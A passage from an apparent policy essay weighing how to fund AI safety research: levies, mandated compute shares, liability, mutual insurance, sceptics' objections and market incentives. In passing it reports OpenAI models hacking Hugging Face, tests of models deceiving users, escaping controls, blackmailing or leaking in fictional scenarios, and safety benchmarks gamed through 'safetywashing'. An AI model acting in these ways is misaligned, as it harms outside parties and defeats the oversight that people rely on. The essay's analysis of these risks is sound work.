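| Senator Elizabeth Warren | Tax based partly on data centres' energy use | Investment in workers |

None of these reports mentions money for safety research. The sponsors mostly want to compensate people for lost jobs or give them a share of the profits. The House bill's rate rises with unemployment, so in effect it treats job losses as the harm. A research levy would be small compared with these taxes. The bill's 3% rate would raise $3 billion on the $100 billion of sales above, three times what the research levy would need to raise. Bridgewater thinks its tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030.

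Sanders pursues his safety aim through government ownership. The government's shares would carry votes, and a seven-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms could use them to stop harmful developments. But ownership could also weaken safety, because a government that owns half of an AI company loses money whenever a safety rule cuts the company's profits. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* lists skewed government incentives among its concerns about such plans.

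### A required share of research

Governments could also leave the money with the companies and tell them what to spend it on. The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, so it did not ask only developers to pay.

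Developers appear to be far below one-third. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of the pledge.

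Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* gives a range of 6% to 12%, but the 12% seems to be the share of research computing that went to work led by AI. The 6% isn't directly comparable with the one-third target because it covers a single week and counts computing but not salaries, which may be a larger part of the cost of safety research. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

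A legal minimum would make companies support safety research, but regulators would have to decide what counts. Much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, so companies could meet the requirement with research they wanted to do anyway. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, tries to avoid this problem by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing on research that they publish, or donate that computing to safety non-profits. A company that used this share to improve its products would bear the whole cost and give the results to its rivals. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies wasted it, and could later rise to 25%.

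As the group admits, publication may lead companies to keep their newest code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it. The research would then be less informative about their most capable models. Regulators would also have to check the shares. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every computing job, and think strong audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error is larger than the starting minimum.

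### Liability

Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. Bengio and colleagues want developers to be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to fund research that prevents it, and the government doesn't have to estimate the risk in advance or choose the projects.

Making developers pay for the damage they cause works badly when that damage could exceed everything they own. Lawyers call such developers judgment-proof. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It would turn down a $500 million research project that eliminated the danger, even though the project would save society $1 billion in expected damage.

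Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses $20 billion as a test because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much, but many of the start-ups probably could not, given their 2025 finances. Trout doesn't think inability to pay is the main problem, though, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. For a start-up, falling behind its rivals is a more immediate threat than a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

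The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way for courts to penalize developers for risking harms too large for anyone to pay for. When a developer causes a smaller accident of a kind linked to a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such accidents may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the link inconsistently, and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety. These are serious problems, and the proposal also does nothing about a catastrophe with no smaller accident before it.

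### Compulsory insurance

An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has an interest in preventing it. If one insurer covers all the leading developers, it also has a reason to fund research that none of them would fund alone. Suppose a testing method costs 10 and would reduce the expected losses of each of five developers by 3. No single developer would pay for it, but an insurer covering all five would, because it would expect to save 15 in claims.

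Trout prefers a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The developers would pay premiums to the mutual, which would spend part of the money on reducing their shared risk and return any surplus to them. A government that made the insurance compulsory would in effect force competing developers into a joint research venture.

Trout expects this to work only if the law is designed carefully:

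- The requirement applies to a few frontier developers and to specific catastrophes. Customers already punish developers for routine faults, so insurance adds less there.
- Each policy covers about $2 billion or more, and the insurer can't exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological, chemical and nuclear harms, which existing policies almost always leave out.
- Developers can't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. The largest companies would otherwise insure themselves and share nothing.
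- The insurer has a strong credit rating, so that it can resist pressure to charge too little.
- Developers are liable for the harm even if they followed normal industry practice. Otherwise a single insurer might prefer to keep standards low, because courts often judge negligence by what the rest of the industry does.

Insurers are unlikely to offer this cover voluntarily. Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few would sell policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. The market would probably fail for policies well above $500 million. A $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year at the 10% rate. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten them with a more expensive pool run by ordinary insurers if they don't.

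The main precedent is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up a mutual insurer and an institute that inspects plants and does research. Operators have to join the institute to buy the insurance, and its inspections affect their premiums. Safety improved across the industry, but federal regulators could also take away an operator's licence, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to insurance. An ordinary insurer covered the operators before 1979 but did not prevent the accident. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, takes this as evidence that mutuals do better than ordinary insurers.

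A mutual would also fund only some kinds of safety research. Trout expects it to support tests for dangerous abilities and ways to control untrustworthy AI agents, because these would reduce claims on existing products. The mutual would have little reason to pay for a new way of building AI, such as LawZero's, so governments or philanthropists would still have to fund that work.

### Harms no company could pay for

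Neither liability nor ordinary insurance can make a company pay for human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the money. Insurance might still help indirectly, because some precautions that prevent a $20 billion disaster should also make a larger one less likely.

Charging developers in advance avoids the problem. In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. An agency would estimate the damage from various disasters and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each one is. It would pay participants more for answers that turn out to be more common than the others predicted. In theory this rewards honesty, provided participants expect most of the others to be honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the agency could ignore a developer's own answers when setting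 that developer's fee.

The fee is in effect a corrective tax and has the same weakness. Even honest experts can be wrong, and a small error in their estimates could raise the fee from $3.3 billion to $330 billion. This is a good reason to start with a levy based on the cost of research, even though such a levy gives developers a much weaker incentive.

### Moving abroad and passing on the cost

Developers might move abroad to avoid a tax. How easily they could avoid it depends on what the government taxes. A company can train its models in another country, but it can't move its customers there. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on token taxes, suggests a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. Such a tax could apply equally to foreign and domestic companies that sell in the country. Sanders's bill instead has rules against moving offshore to escape the tax.

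A sales tax doesn't cover a company's internal use of its models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one leading developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went on something other than serving paying customers. If much of the danger comes from models that developers use to build better models, a sales tax taxes the wrong activity, though it would still raise money for research.

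Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Supporters of a corrective tax partly intend this, since they think a product that puts strangers at risk should cost more. How the cost would be split among customers, investors and staff depends on the market.

In Gan's model, extra safety research can use chips that now serve customers or chips that now develop stronger models. Taking chips from customers reduces service today, while taking them from development delays both better models and the day when development ends and its chips can serve customers. With Gan's baseline numbers, taking chips from customers sacrifices less if customers would get more than 63.5% of all computing once development ends. Below that share, slowing development sacrifices less. The threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe starts at 75% or 25%.

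The answer also changes if development uses more than about 64% of computing today, because taking some away then causes less delay. On the accounts that Gan cites, slowing development would be cheaper even if customers could later use every chip this freed. This favours a charge on computing used for development over a tax on sales, although the result comes from a single model of a hypothetical 18-month period of very fast progress.

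### Developers who pay their own evaluators

If developers fund the people who check their work, they may influence the results. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which independent evaluators, overseen by the Commerce Department, would decide whether a model is dangerous enough to halt. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, developers could pay the evaluators' salaries, which would create a conflict of interest.

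A compulsory levy reduces this problem if a public body collects the money and chooses the evaluators. A developer that dislikes a report then can't withhold payment or hire a more lenient evaluator. A mutual is more open to developers' influence, because they would elect its board. They would have some reason to be strict with one another, since a disaster at one company could damage them all, but they would also share an interest in low premiums and few restrictions. A government that relied on a mutual to fund research would need a separate body to decide whether models are safe to release.

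### Using a levy to fund a subsidy

Making developers pay doesn't remove the need for subsidies. Suppose the safety method saves everyone else 20, as before, but only 3 of that is harm from the developer's own model. The other 17 is research that rivals no longer have to repeat. A corrective tax of 3 raises the method's value to the developer from 6 to 9, which is still less than its cost of 10. The developer therefore refuses, and society loses a net gain of 16. Raising the tax above the harm would penalise the developer for not giving its rivals free research. A subsidy of just over 1 would make the method worthwhile for the developer, and a levy on all developers could pay for it.

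Governments can decide who pays the levy separately from which research to subsidize. They can charge companies in proportion to their sales or computing, and give the money to whoever does the most useful research, including universities and non-profits that create none of the risk. Trout's 2024 proposal combines the two by using the fees to match what developers contribute to shared safety projects. Governments could combine them in other ways, and they would have to avoid diverting the money in later budgets.

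A government with a levy may also be tempted to spend whatever it raises. If annual AI sales doubled to $200 billion, a 1% levy would raise $2 billion a year, whether or not researchers had twice as many good projects. The government should first decide how much research is worth funding, then set the rate to match. If only $200 million of research a year were worth funding, a 0.1% levy on those sales would be enough.

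## The case against large subsidies

Some critics think that very little of this research deserves public money. Some of them consider an AI catastrophe too speculative to plan for, while others fear it so much that they see research grants as a distraction from preventing it. Most of their arguments are far stronger against a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars than against one of a few hundred million.

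### Budgets built on guesses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument against basing policy on estimates of the risk, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail here. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but nothing like human extinction through AI has ever happened. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the odds of a huge asteroid strike from physics and the record of small strikes, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. The third is to rely on personal judgement, but people's judgements of this risk differ enormously.

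After months of trying to persuade one another, participants in a forecasting tournament in late 2022 still disagreed widely about the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too small to see on a chart.

A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecasters to trust on rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to tell reliably which was better. Forecasters could therefore overstate the probability of rare disasters a thousandfold without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too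 high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it.

Economists at the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, say there are no reliable estimates of the cost or probability of an AI catastrophe (Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin, 2025, *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*). They warn governments against choosing which technologies to back, and doubt that AI research as a whole is short of money.

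According to Truthout, President Donald Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax and has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He offers no estimate of his own, but his view matters because his administration writes the budget request for the US centre.

Even on the sceptics' numbers, a small programme can be worth its cost. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the specialist forecasters' 0.38% risk is about 0.05% per decade. Removing all of a decade's risk would save about 160,000 American lives on average, worth some $570 billion at Shulman and Thornley's cautious values for a life. Their $10 billion AI programme would break even if it removed about 2% of that risk. Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP a year would cost $3.1 trillion over the decade, which is more than the benefit of removing the risk completely.

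The small programme also fails if the risk is low enough. If the chance of extinction this decade is 1 in a million, removing it would save 330 American lives on average, worth about $1.2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can rule out a risk this low. The same is true of a 1% risk, however. Aryeh Englander makes this objection in a comment on their essay, arguing that if the forecasts are unreliable, a government should check that its policy also works out well if the risk is high.

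In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to separate chance from ignorance. He notes that in one study, one group put the risk at 0.1% and another at 25%. He would ask each expert for three numbers that add up to one: how strongly the evidence points to a catastrophe, how strongly it points to none, and how much is unknown. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, claiming full knowledge of the odds, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, admitting to knowing almost nothing.

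These two experts should want different budgets. The first can calculate what reducing the risk is worth, while the second should mostly want to fund research into the risk, such as tests of whether models deceive their users or escape controls. Many sceptics would accept that kind of spending. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Wallsten and colleagues want public research and better measurement of AI by the federal standards agency, NIST.

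Better forecasts of extinction probably won't settle this, because they could be checked only once it was too late. Forecasts of nearer events could help. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that explicit probabilities at least let people see who has been right about AI's progress. But another reader of the essay points out that companies already try to make their products controllable, so it is hard to say what the risk would be if nobody worked on reducing it.

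### Harms that people can already see

If estimates of the large risks are guesswork, a government might do more good by spending the same money on harms it can observe. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern about extinction distracts from the damage AI does today. A government can measure the results of a programme against fraud or dangerous medical advice within a few years and end it if it isn't working, which it can't do with a programme meant to prevent a single catastrophe.

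The two aims overlap, however. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) cites reported suicides linked to chatbots with poor or missing safeguards, and research on making models behave as intended could help prevent both such deaths and larger disasters. The choice is harder for work that helps only with future systems, such as proofs about superhuman AI. To settle it, funders would have to publish what each project is meant to prevent and compare its cost with that of programmes with measurable results. The break-even figures above would then apply only to the projects that need them.

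### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Another objection is that advanced AI is dangerous and subsidies could make it more so. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that race to build a powerful AI system. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises the firm's chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

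Two equations describe what the computing buys:

*p* = *B* × *x*^*β*

*s* = *A* × *y*^*α* / *p*^*θ*

A firm uses *x* computing for performance and *y* for safety. Its performance is *p*, and *s* is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so an *s* of 10 means 10 to 1. *A* and *B* measure how productive the firm is. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how fast safety and performance improve with computing, and *θ* measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. This added difficulty is part of what AI researchers call the safety tax, the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one.

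Suppose two identical firms each have odds of 10 to 1, and that safety and performance both rise with the square root of computing, so *α* and *β* are 0.5. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar assumption about capability research, in which four times the computing doubles the pace. A subsidy now leads both firms to use four times as much computing for each purpose. The extra safety work doubles the odds, but performance also doubles, which makes each system harder to keep safe:

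- If *θ* is 0.5, the job becomes 1.4 times as hard. The odds improve to about 14 to 1, and the chance that at least one firm causes a disaster falls from 17% to 13%.
- If *θ* is 2, the job becomes four times as hard. The odds drop to 5 to 1, and the chance of a disaster rises to 31%.

In general, cheaper computing for identical firms makes a disaster less likely only if *α* is greater than *θ* × *β*. This means the extra computing must improve safety more than the extra performance reduces it.

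A government might hope to avoid the problem by helping only the more careful firm. Suppose winning is worth 100, and a disaster would cost the careful firm 40 and its rival 30. Solving the model with *θ* at 2, and with the other inputs chosen so that the chance of a disaster starts at about 13%, gives these results:

| Price the careful firm pays for computing | Its chance of winning | Chance of a disaster |
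|---|---|---|
| Same as its rival | 50% | 13.2% |
| Half | 56% | 13.9% |
| A tenth | 68% | 14.3% |
| A hundredth | 79% | 12.5% |
| A thousandth | 86% | 10.0% |

At half price, the careful firm uses 2.3 times as much computing for safety as before. It also uses about 1.65 times as much for performance, because winning is still worth 100. The extra safety computing multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 1.5, but the extra performance computing divides them by 1.65, so the odds fall from about 14:1 to 13:1. Its rival is now less likely to win and so has less to lose from a disaster, which leads it to cut its safety computing by about 5%. Only an enormous subsidy puts the careful firm far enough ahead to concentrate on safety.

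Jensen and colleagues find, across many combinations of inputs, that subsidising a firm only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. Subsidising a firm that takes safety far more seriously usually lowers the risk, but only if the danger comes from the winner of the race and not from every firm in it. The result for enormous subsidies also assumes that firms want performance only to win. If they value a better system for its own sake, the subsidised firm might keep raising performance after its rivals have dropped out.

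The obvious reply is to subsidise only safety work. If the careful firm in the example gets half-price computing for safety and pays full price for performance, the chance of a disaster falls from 13.2% to 12.4%. The firm also uses about an eighth more computing for performance, because a safer system is less risky to improve, and this offsets some of the gain. The model is therefore a much stronger argument against subsidising computing that developers can use as they like than against grants for safety research. A discount limited to safety would still require someone to check how the firm uses the chips.

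Nobody has good measurements of *α* or *θ*. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves steadily on some tests as computing power increases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because its results are harder to measure, which would make *α* comparatively small. Developers could help settle this by reporting how safety changes when they increase both safety and capability research on the same family of models.

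### Safety research that speeds up AI

Grants for safety research could still do harm if the research makes AI more capable. People prefer intelligent assistants, so a method that trains a model to give the answers people want may also make it better at most tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that companies can't make full use of systems they can't control, so poor alignment may be slowing AI down. If so, solving alignment would speed it up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that separating safety from capabilities is a false dichotomy. He was defending the building of stronger models, but a critic could quote him to argue against subsidies.

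*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models when a safety fund would do more harm than good. In the model, developers pay a fee when they pool resources, and the money goes to alignment research. Some of the funded work leaks into capabilities and speeds up the race. Above a critical level of leakage, a larger fund makes things worse. For example, if a dollar of leaked work did three times as much harm as a dollar of safety work did good, the fund would be harmful once more than a quarter of its money leaked.

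To limit leakage, funders would need to recognise it, and the usual measures of safety are poor at detecting it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran a few dozen language models through a set of ordinary capability tests and combined the results into one capability score for each model. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (identical order).

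| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
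| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined tracked general capability. A developer could raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model and call this progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. They also warn that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants.

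Later studies support part of this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 tests and got similar results for models released before and after October 2024. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other tests of the same thing. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One popular bias test seems to measure mainly reasoning, and it is often the only one that companies report for new commercial models. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, however, do measure something separate from capability.

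The link between capability and safety is weaker in tests of how models act. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safe behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 models working as agents. Their knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With twice as many models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) compared 192 models on eight safety tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's abstract of the paper, strictness in refusing, truthfulness and the handling of harmful contexts explain most of the differences among them.

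Scores on a safety test can be independent of a model's general capability and still be a bad basis for paying researchers. On one test that Wang and colleagues examined, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models. A government that paid for higher scores on that test could get no improvement in safety for its money.

None of these studies measures leakage directly. They show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests, not how often safety research makes models more capable. A funder could measure this by asking grant holders to apply each new method to a model, changing nothing else, and report the model's safety and capability before and after. It could also check a few years later whether developers had used the method mainly to improve their products.

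Funders can also choose safety work that is unlikely to help build more capable AI. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* used a language model to classify 477 safety papers and posts, mostly from recent years. Only 2.7% needed the most capable models of their time for their main result, while 64% needed only older or weaker models, or none. That 64% included all 43 works on theory and 87% of the 104 on understanding the inner workings of models. Governments can therefore fund a lot of safety research without paying anyone to advance the frontier, though results that need only weak models could still help to build strong ones.

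### Research in place of rules

Some of the people most worried about AI fear that governments will fund research instead of slowing development. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to the most powerful training runs, argued in 2023 that capabilities were advancing vastly faster than alignment. On this view, a minister who announces a new safety institute can seem to have dealt with the problem while companies carry on as before. Truthout quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who doubts that anyone will address the risks without strong measures that change companies' incentives to test their models and fix problems, and a grant to a university does not change those incentives.

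Faster development also reduces what a research budget can achieve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Suppose a country spends £100 million a year on safety research and a new generation arrives every year. If the interval shrinks to six months, the country spends only £50 million per generation unless it doubles its budget. Even doubling it might not be enough, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

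Gan distinguishes the danger of each step to a stronger AI model from the danger that builds up every month while people use the existing ones. Slowing AI development adds to the second danger without changing the first. Safety research reduces both dangers for every later model, so the knowledge is worth more if researchers gain it early. Governments also know how to give out grants, whereas *From AGI to ASI* still lists how to design a slowdown in practice, through taxes or bans, as an open question.

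The best reply is that rules and research depend on each other. A government can't enforce a limit on dangerous models without tests that identify them, and a slowdown is worth much more if researchers use the extra time. The European Union already pays for help with monitoring the models it regulates. This shows that the two can go together, but a government might still use one as an excuse to avoid the other, and there seems to be no study of whether this has happened with AI. Researchers could look at whether legislators who vote for safety funding become less likely to support binding rules, and whether companies lobby for funding when such rules are under discussion.

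### Who controls the money

Public funders can also come to serve the industry they are supposed to check, which political scientists call capture. A testing institute needs access to models before their release. Where no law requires companies to provide this access, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with them, because a company might respond to a critical report by withholding its next model.

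Politicians can also distort the research, and the renaming and missing leadership at the US centre suggest how vulnerable such a body can be to political pressure. A government with bad intentions could also use the results of alignment research. The methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make anthrax could stop it from discussing a protest, a danger described in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a related argument about catastrophes: the better people can control an AI system, the more a malicious person can do with it.

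Both papers support continuing alignment research. The first argues that badly aligned systems pose too great a danger to stop it, especially as they act with less human oversight. The second recommends directing money towards methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone detailed control over what a system does. It also recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the work. Public funders could easily make this assessment a condition of their grants.

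Relying on private money wouldn't remove the problem, since companies and philanthropists also have interests. Governments can reduce it by spreading grants across several bodies and publishing all results, including unwelcome ones. Whether this is enough depends on how the institutes behave under pressure. The British institute has worked under governments of both main parties, so researchers could check whether its choice of topics shifted with the government. They could also check whether it reports faults as readily in models from companies that give it early access as in models from other companies.

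## How much safety research firms would do without public money

A subsidy is wasted if it pays for research that a developer would have done anyway. In the earlier example, the safety method cost 10 and saved its developer 6, so the developer would not pursue it without help. Governments therefore need to know how much of the benefit developers keep, which varies widely between kinds of safety work. Developers benefit from stopping a chatbot from inventing refund policies, because those errors lose them customers, but they keep less of the benefit of stopping it from explaining how to make anthrax, because most of the people this endangers have never paid for a chatbot.

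### Why business customers pay for safer models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If so, developers can earn money from some safety research. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this could work.

The model has one AI provider and several competing firms that use its system. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation. More safety training makes these accidents rarer. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training suits its business better and helps only that agency.

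The provider chooses its training first and then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then decides how much training to add, and the agencies compete for customers.

In this model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly. It still has a reason to prevent them, because a safer chatbot is worth more to an agency and the two sides split the added value. Suppose the provider's training would save each of five agencies the 10 it would otherwise spend on its own training. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, each agency pays 5 more for the chatbot, and the provider earns an extra 25. The provider would do this training if it cost 20, but not if it cost 30, even though the agencies would save 50 in total.

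### Customers who spend too much and a provider that spends too little

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because another agency has lost them. Competition therefore leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. Each agency aims for a total amount of training, *t*, which includes whatever the provider has already done:

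*t* = (*β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Here *b* is how much accidents cost the agency, *A* is how strongly its profit responds to lower costs, *λ* is the price of training, and *β* is how quickly accidents decline as training increases.

For example, suppose five agencies offer services that are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), and *β* is 1. A cost reduction worth $1 at an agency's current sales raises its profit by $1.41, because the agency also wins customers from rivals. The same reduction raises the industry's total profit by only 38 cents, and the combined gains of firms and customers by $1.19. Each agency therefore aims for almost twice as much training as would be best for the industry, and about 9% more than would be best for firms and customers together.

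The provider tends to collect too little training data. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, and four times as much data is worth only twice as much to an agency. As long as the agencies also do some training, a provider that charges a flat subscription collects a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. If it charges for each use, it collects only about an eighth of that amount in the five-agency example. A per-use charge makes an agency less competitive, so the agency resists it harder and the provider keeps less of the value.

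The provider does more training when it has more customers, since each one pays a fee. Fiercer competition among a fixed number of customers doesn't reliably increase training, and it lowers those customers' profits, which can give them less reason to pay for safety.

With several providers instead of one, Tsoy expects lower fees but the same spending on safety, provided that customers find it hard to switch.

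### Audits, fines and subsidies in the model

Suppose each of the five agencies wants 10 units of training. The provider supplies 4, and each agency adds 6. If a subsidy raises the provider's supply to 7, each agency cuts its own training to 3. The total stays at 10, so the chatbots are no safer, but the agencies save 15 units of training between them.

Economists call it crowding out when public money replaces private spending in this way. Subsidizing the agencies' own training would make the chatbots safer, because the agencies decide whether to add an eleventh unit. Subsidizing the provider improves safety only if the provider does so much training that the agencies have stopped adding any of their own.

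Tsoy also looks at rules and penalties, assuming that regulators can enforce them perfectly:

- A minimum standard for the agencies' finished chatbots changes nothing if it is below the 10 units they already want. A higher standard makes the chatbots safer, but a very strict one could lead agencies to stop using AI.
- An audit that makes the provider supply 7 units has the same effect on safety as the subsidy, but the provider pays. A moderate requirement raises the industry's profits, because the provider was doing too little. A very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.
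- Higher fines for accidents increase *b*, so firms spend more on safety and earn less from AI.
- Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost back to them.

Audits and fines improve safety without a research budget, while subsidies leave firms with higher profits but cost taxpayers money. Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of the provider's subsidy by taxing the firms that benefit.

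### Harm to people outside the market

Tsoy's model covers small, frequent errors and leaves out catastrophes. Its main measure of welfare adds firms' profits to what customers gain from buying their services, but doesn't subtract the harm that accidents do to those customers. Tsoy subtracts this harm in an appendix and finds that the best level of safety spending can fall. This is because safer chatbots lower firms' costs, so firms sell more, and each sale brings some harm that training can't remove.

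The model leaves out people who are neither buyers nor sellers, but its formula shows what would happen to them. If an accident costs an agency nothing, *b* is zero and the agency spends nothing on preventing it, so the provider can't charge more for preventing it.

In practice, developers face some of the consequences when their models harm outsiders. OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. But Hugging Face is a well-known company, and the attack had already happened. Developers have much less reason to act when victims can't tell whose model harmed them, or when the disaster has never occurred.

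Trout similarly argues that competition should produce plenty of research on stopping chatbots from making things up, because the company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Research on rare disasters brings no such reward. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question included biased AI among its examples of safety research, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. This is weak evidence, because the survey measured experts' opinions, not what companies do.

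### Benefits that go to rivals

Even when research would help a developer's own customers, rivals may get much of the benefit. Richard Nelson gave the classic explanation in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A firm can't predict which products basic research will improve, and many will be products it doesn't make. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow added that knowledge is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge an idea without seeing it and no longer need to pay once they have.

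Trout applies this reasoning to AI. Developers have worked hard to refine methods that train models on people's ratings of their answers, because each refinement improves a product. A fundamentally different way of building AI would take years of expensive work, and rivals could copy the result. Trout therefore suspects that companies do too little exploratory safety research.

Economists have measured the gap between private and social returns from research in general. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, studied American companies from 1981 to 2001. A company's research can help others working on similar technology but hurt those selling similar products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated these effects by measuring how much companies' patents and product lines overlapped. They used changes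 in tax credits to find increases in research unrelated to a company's prospects. An extra $100 of research yielded about $55 a year for society, including $21 for the company that paid for it.

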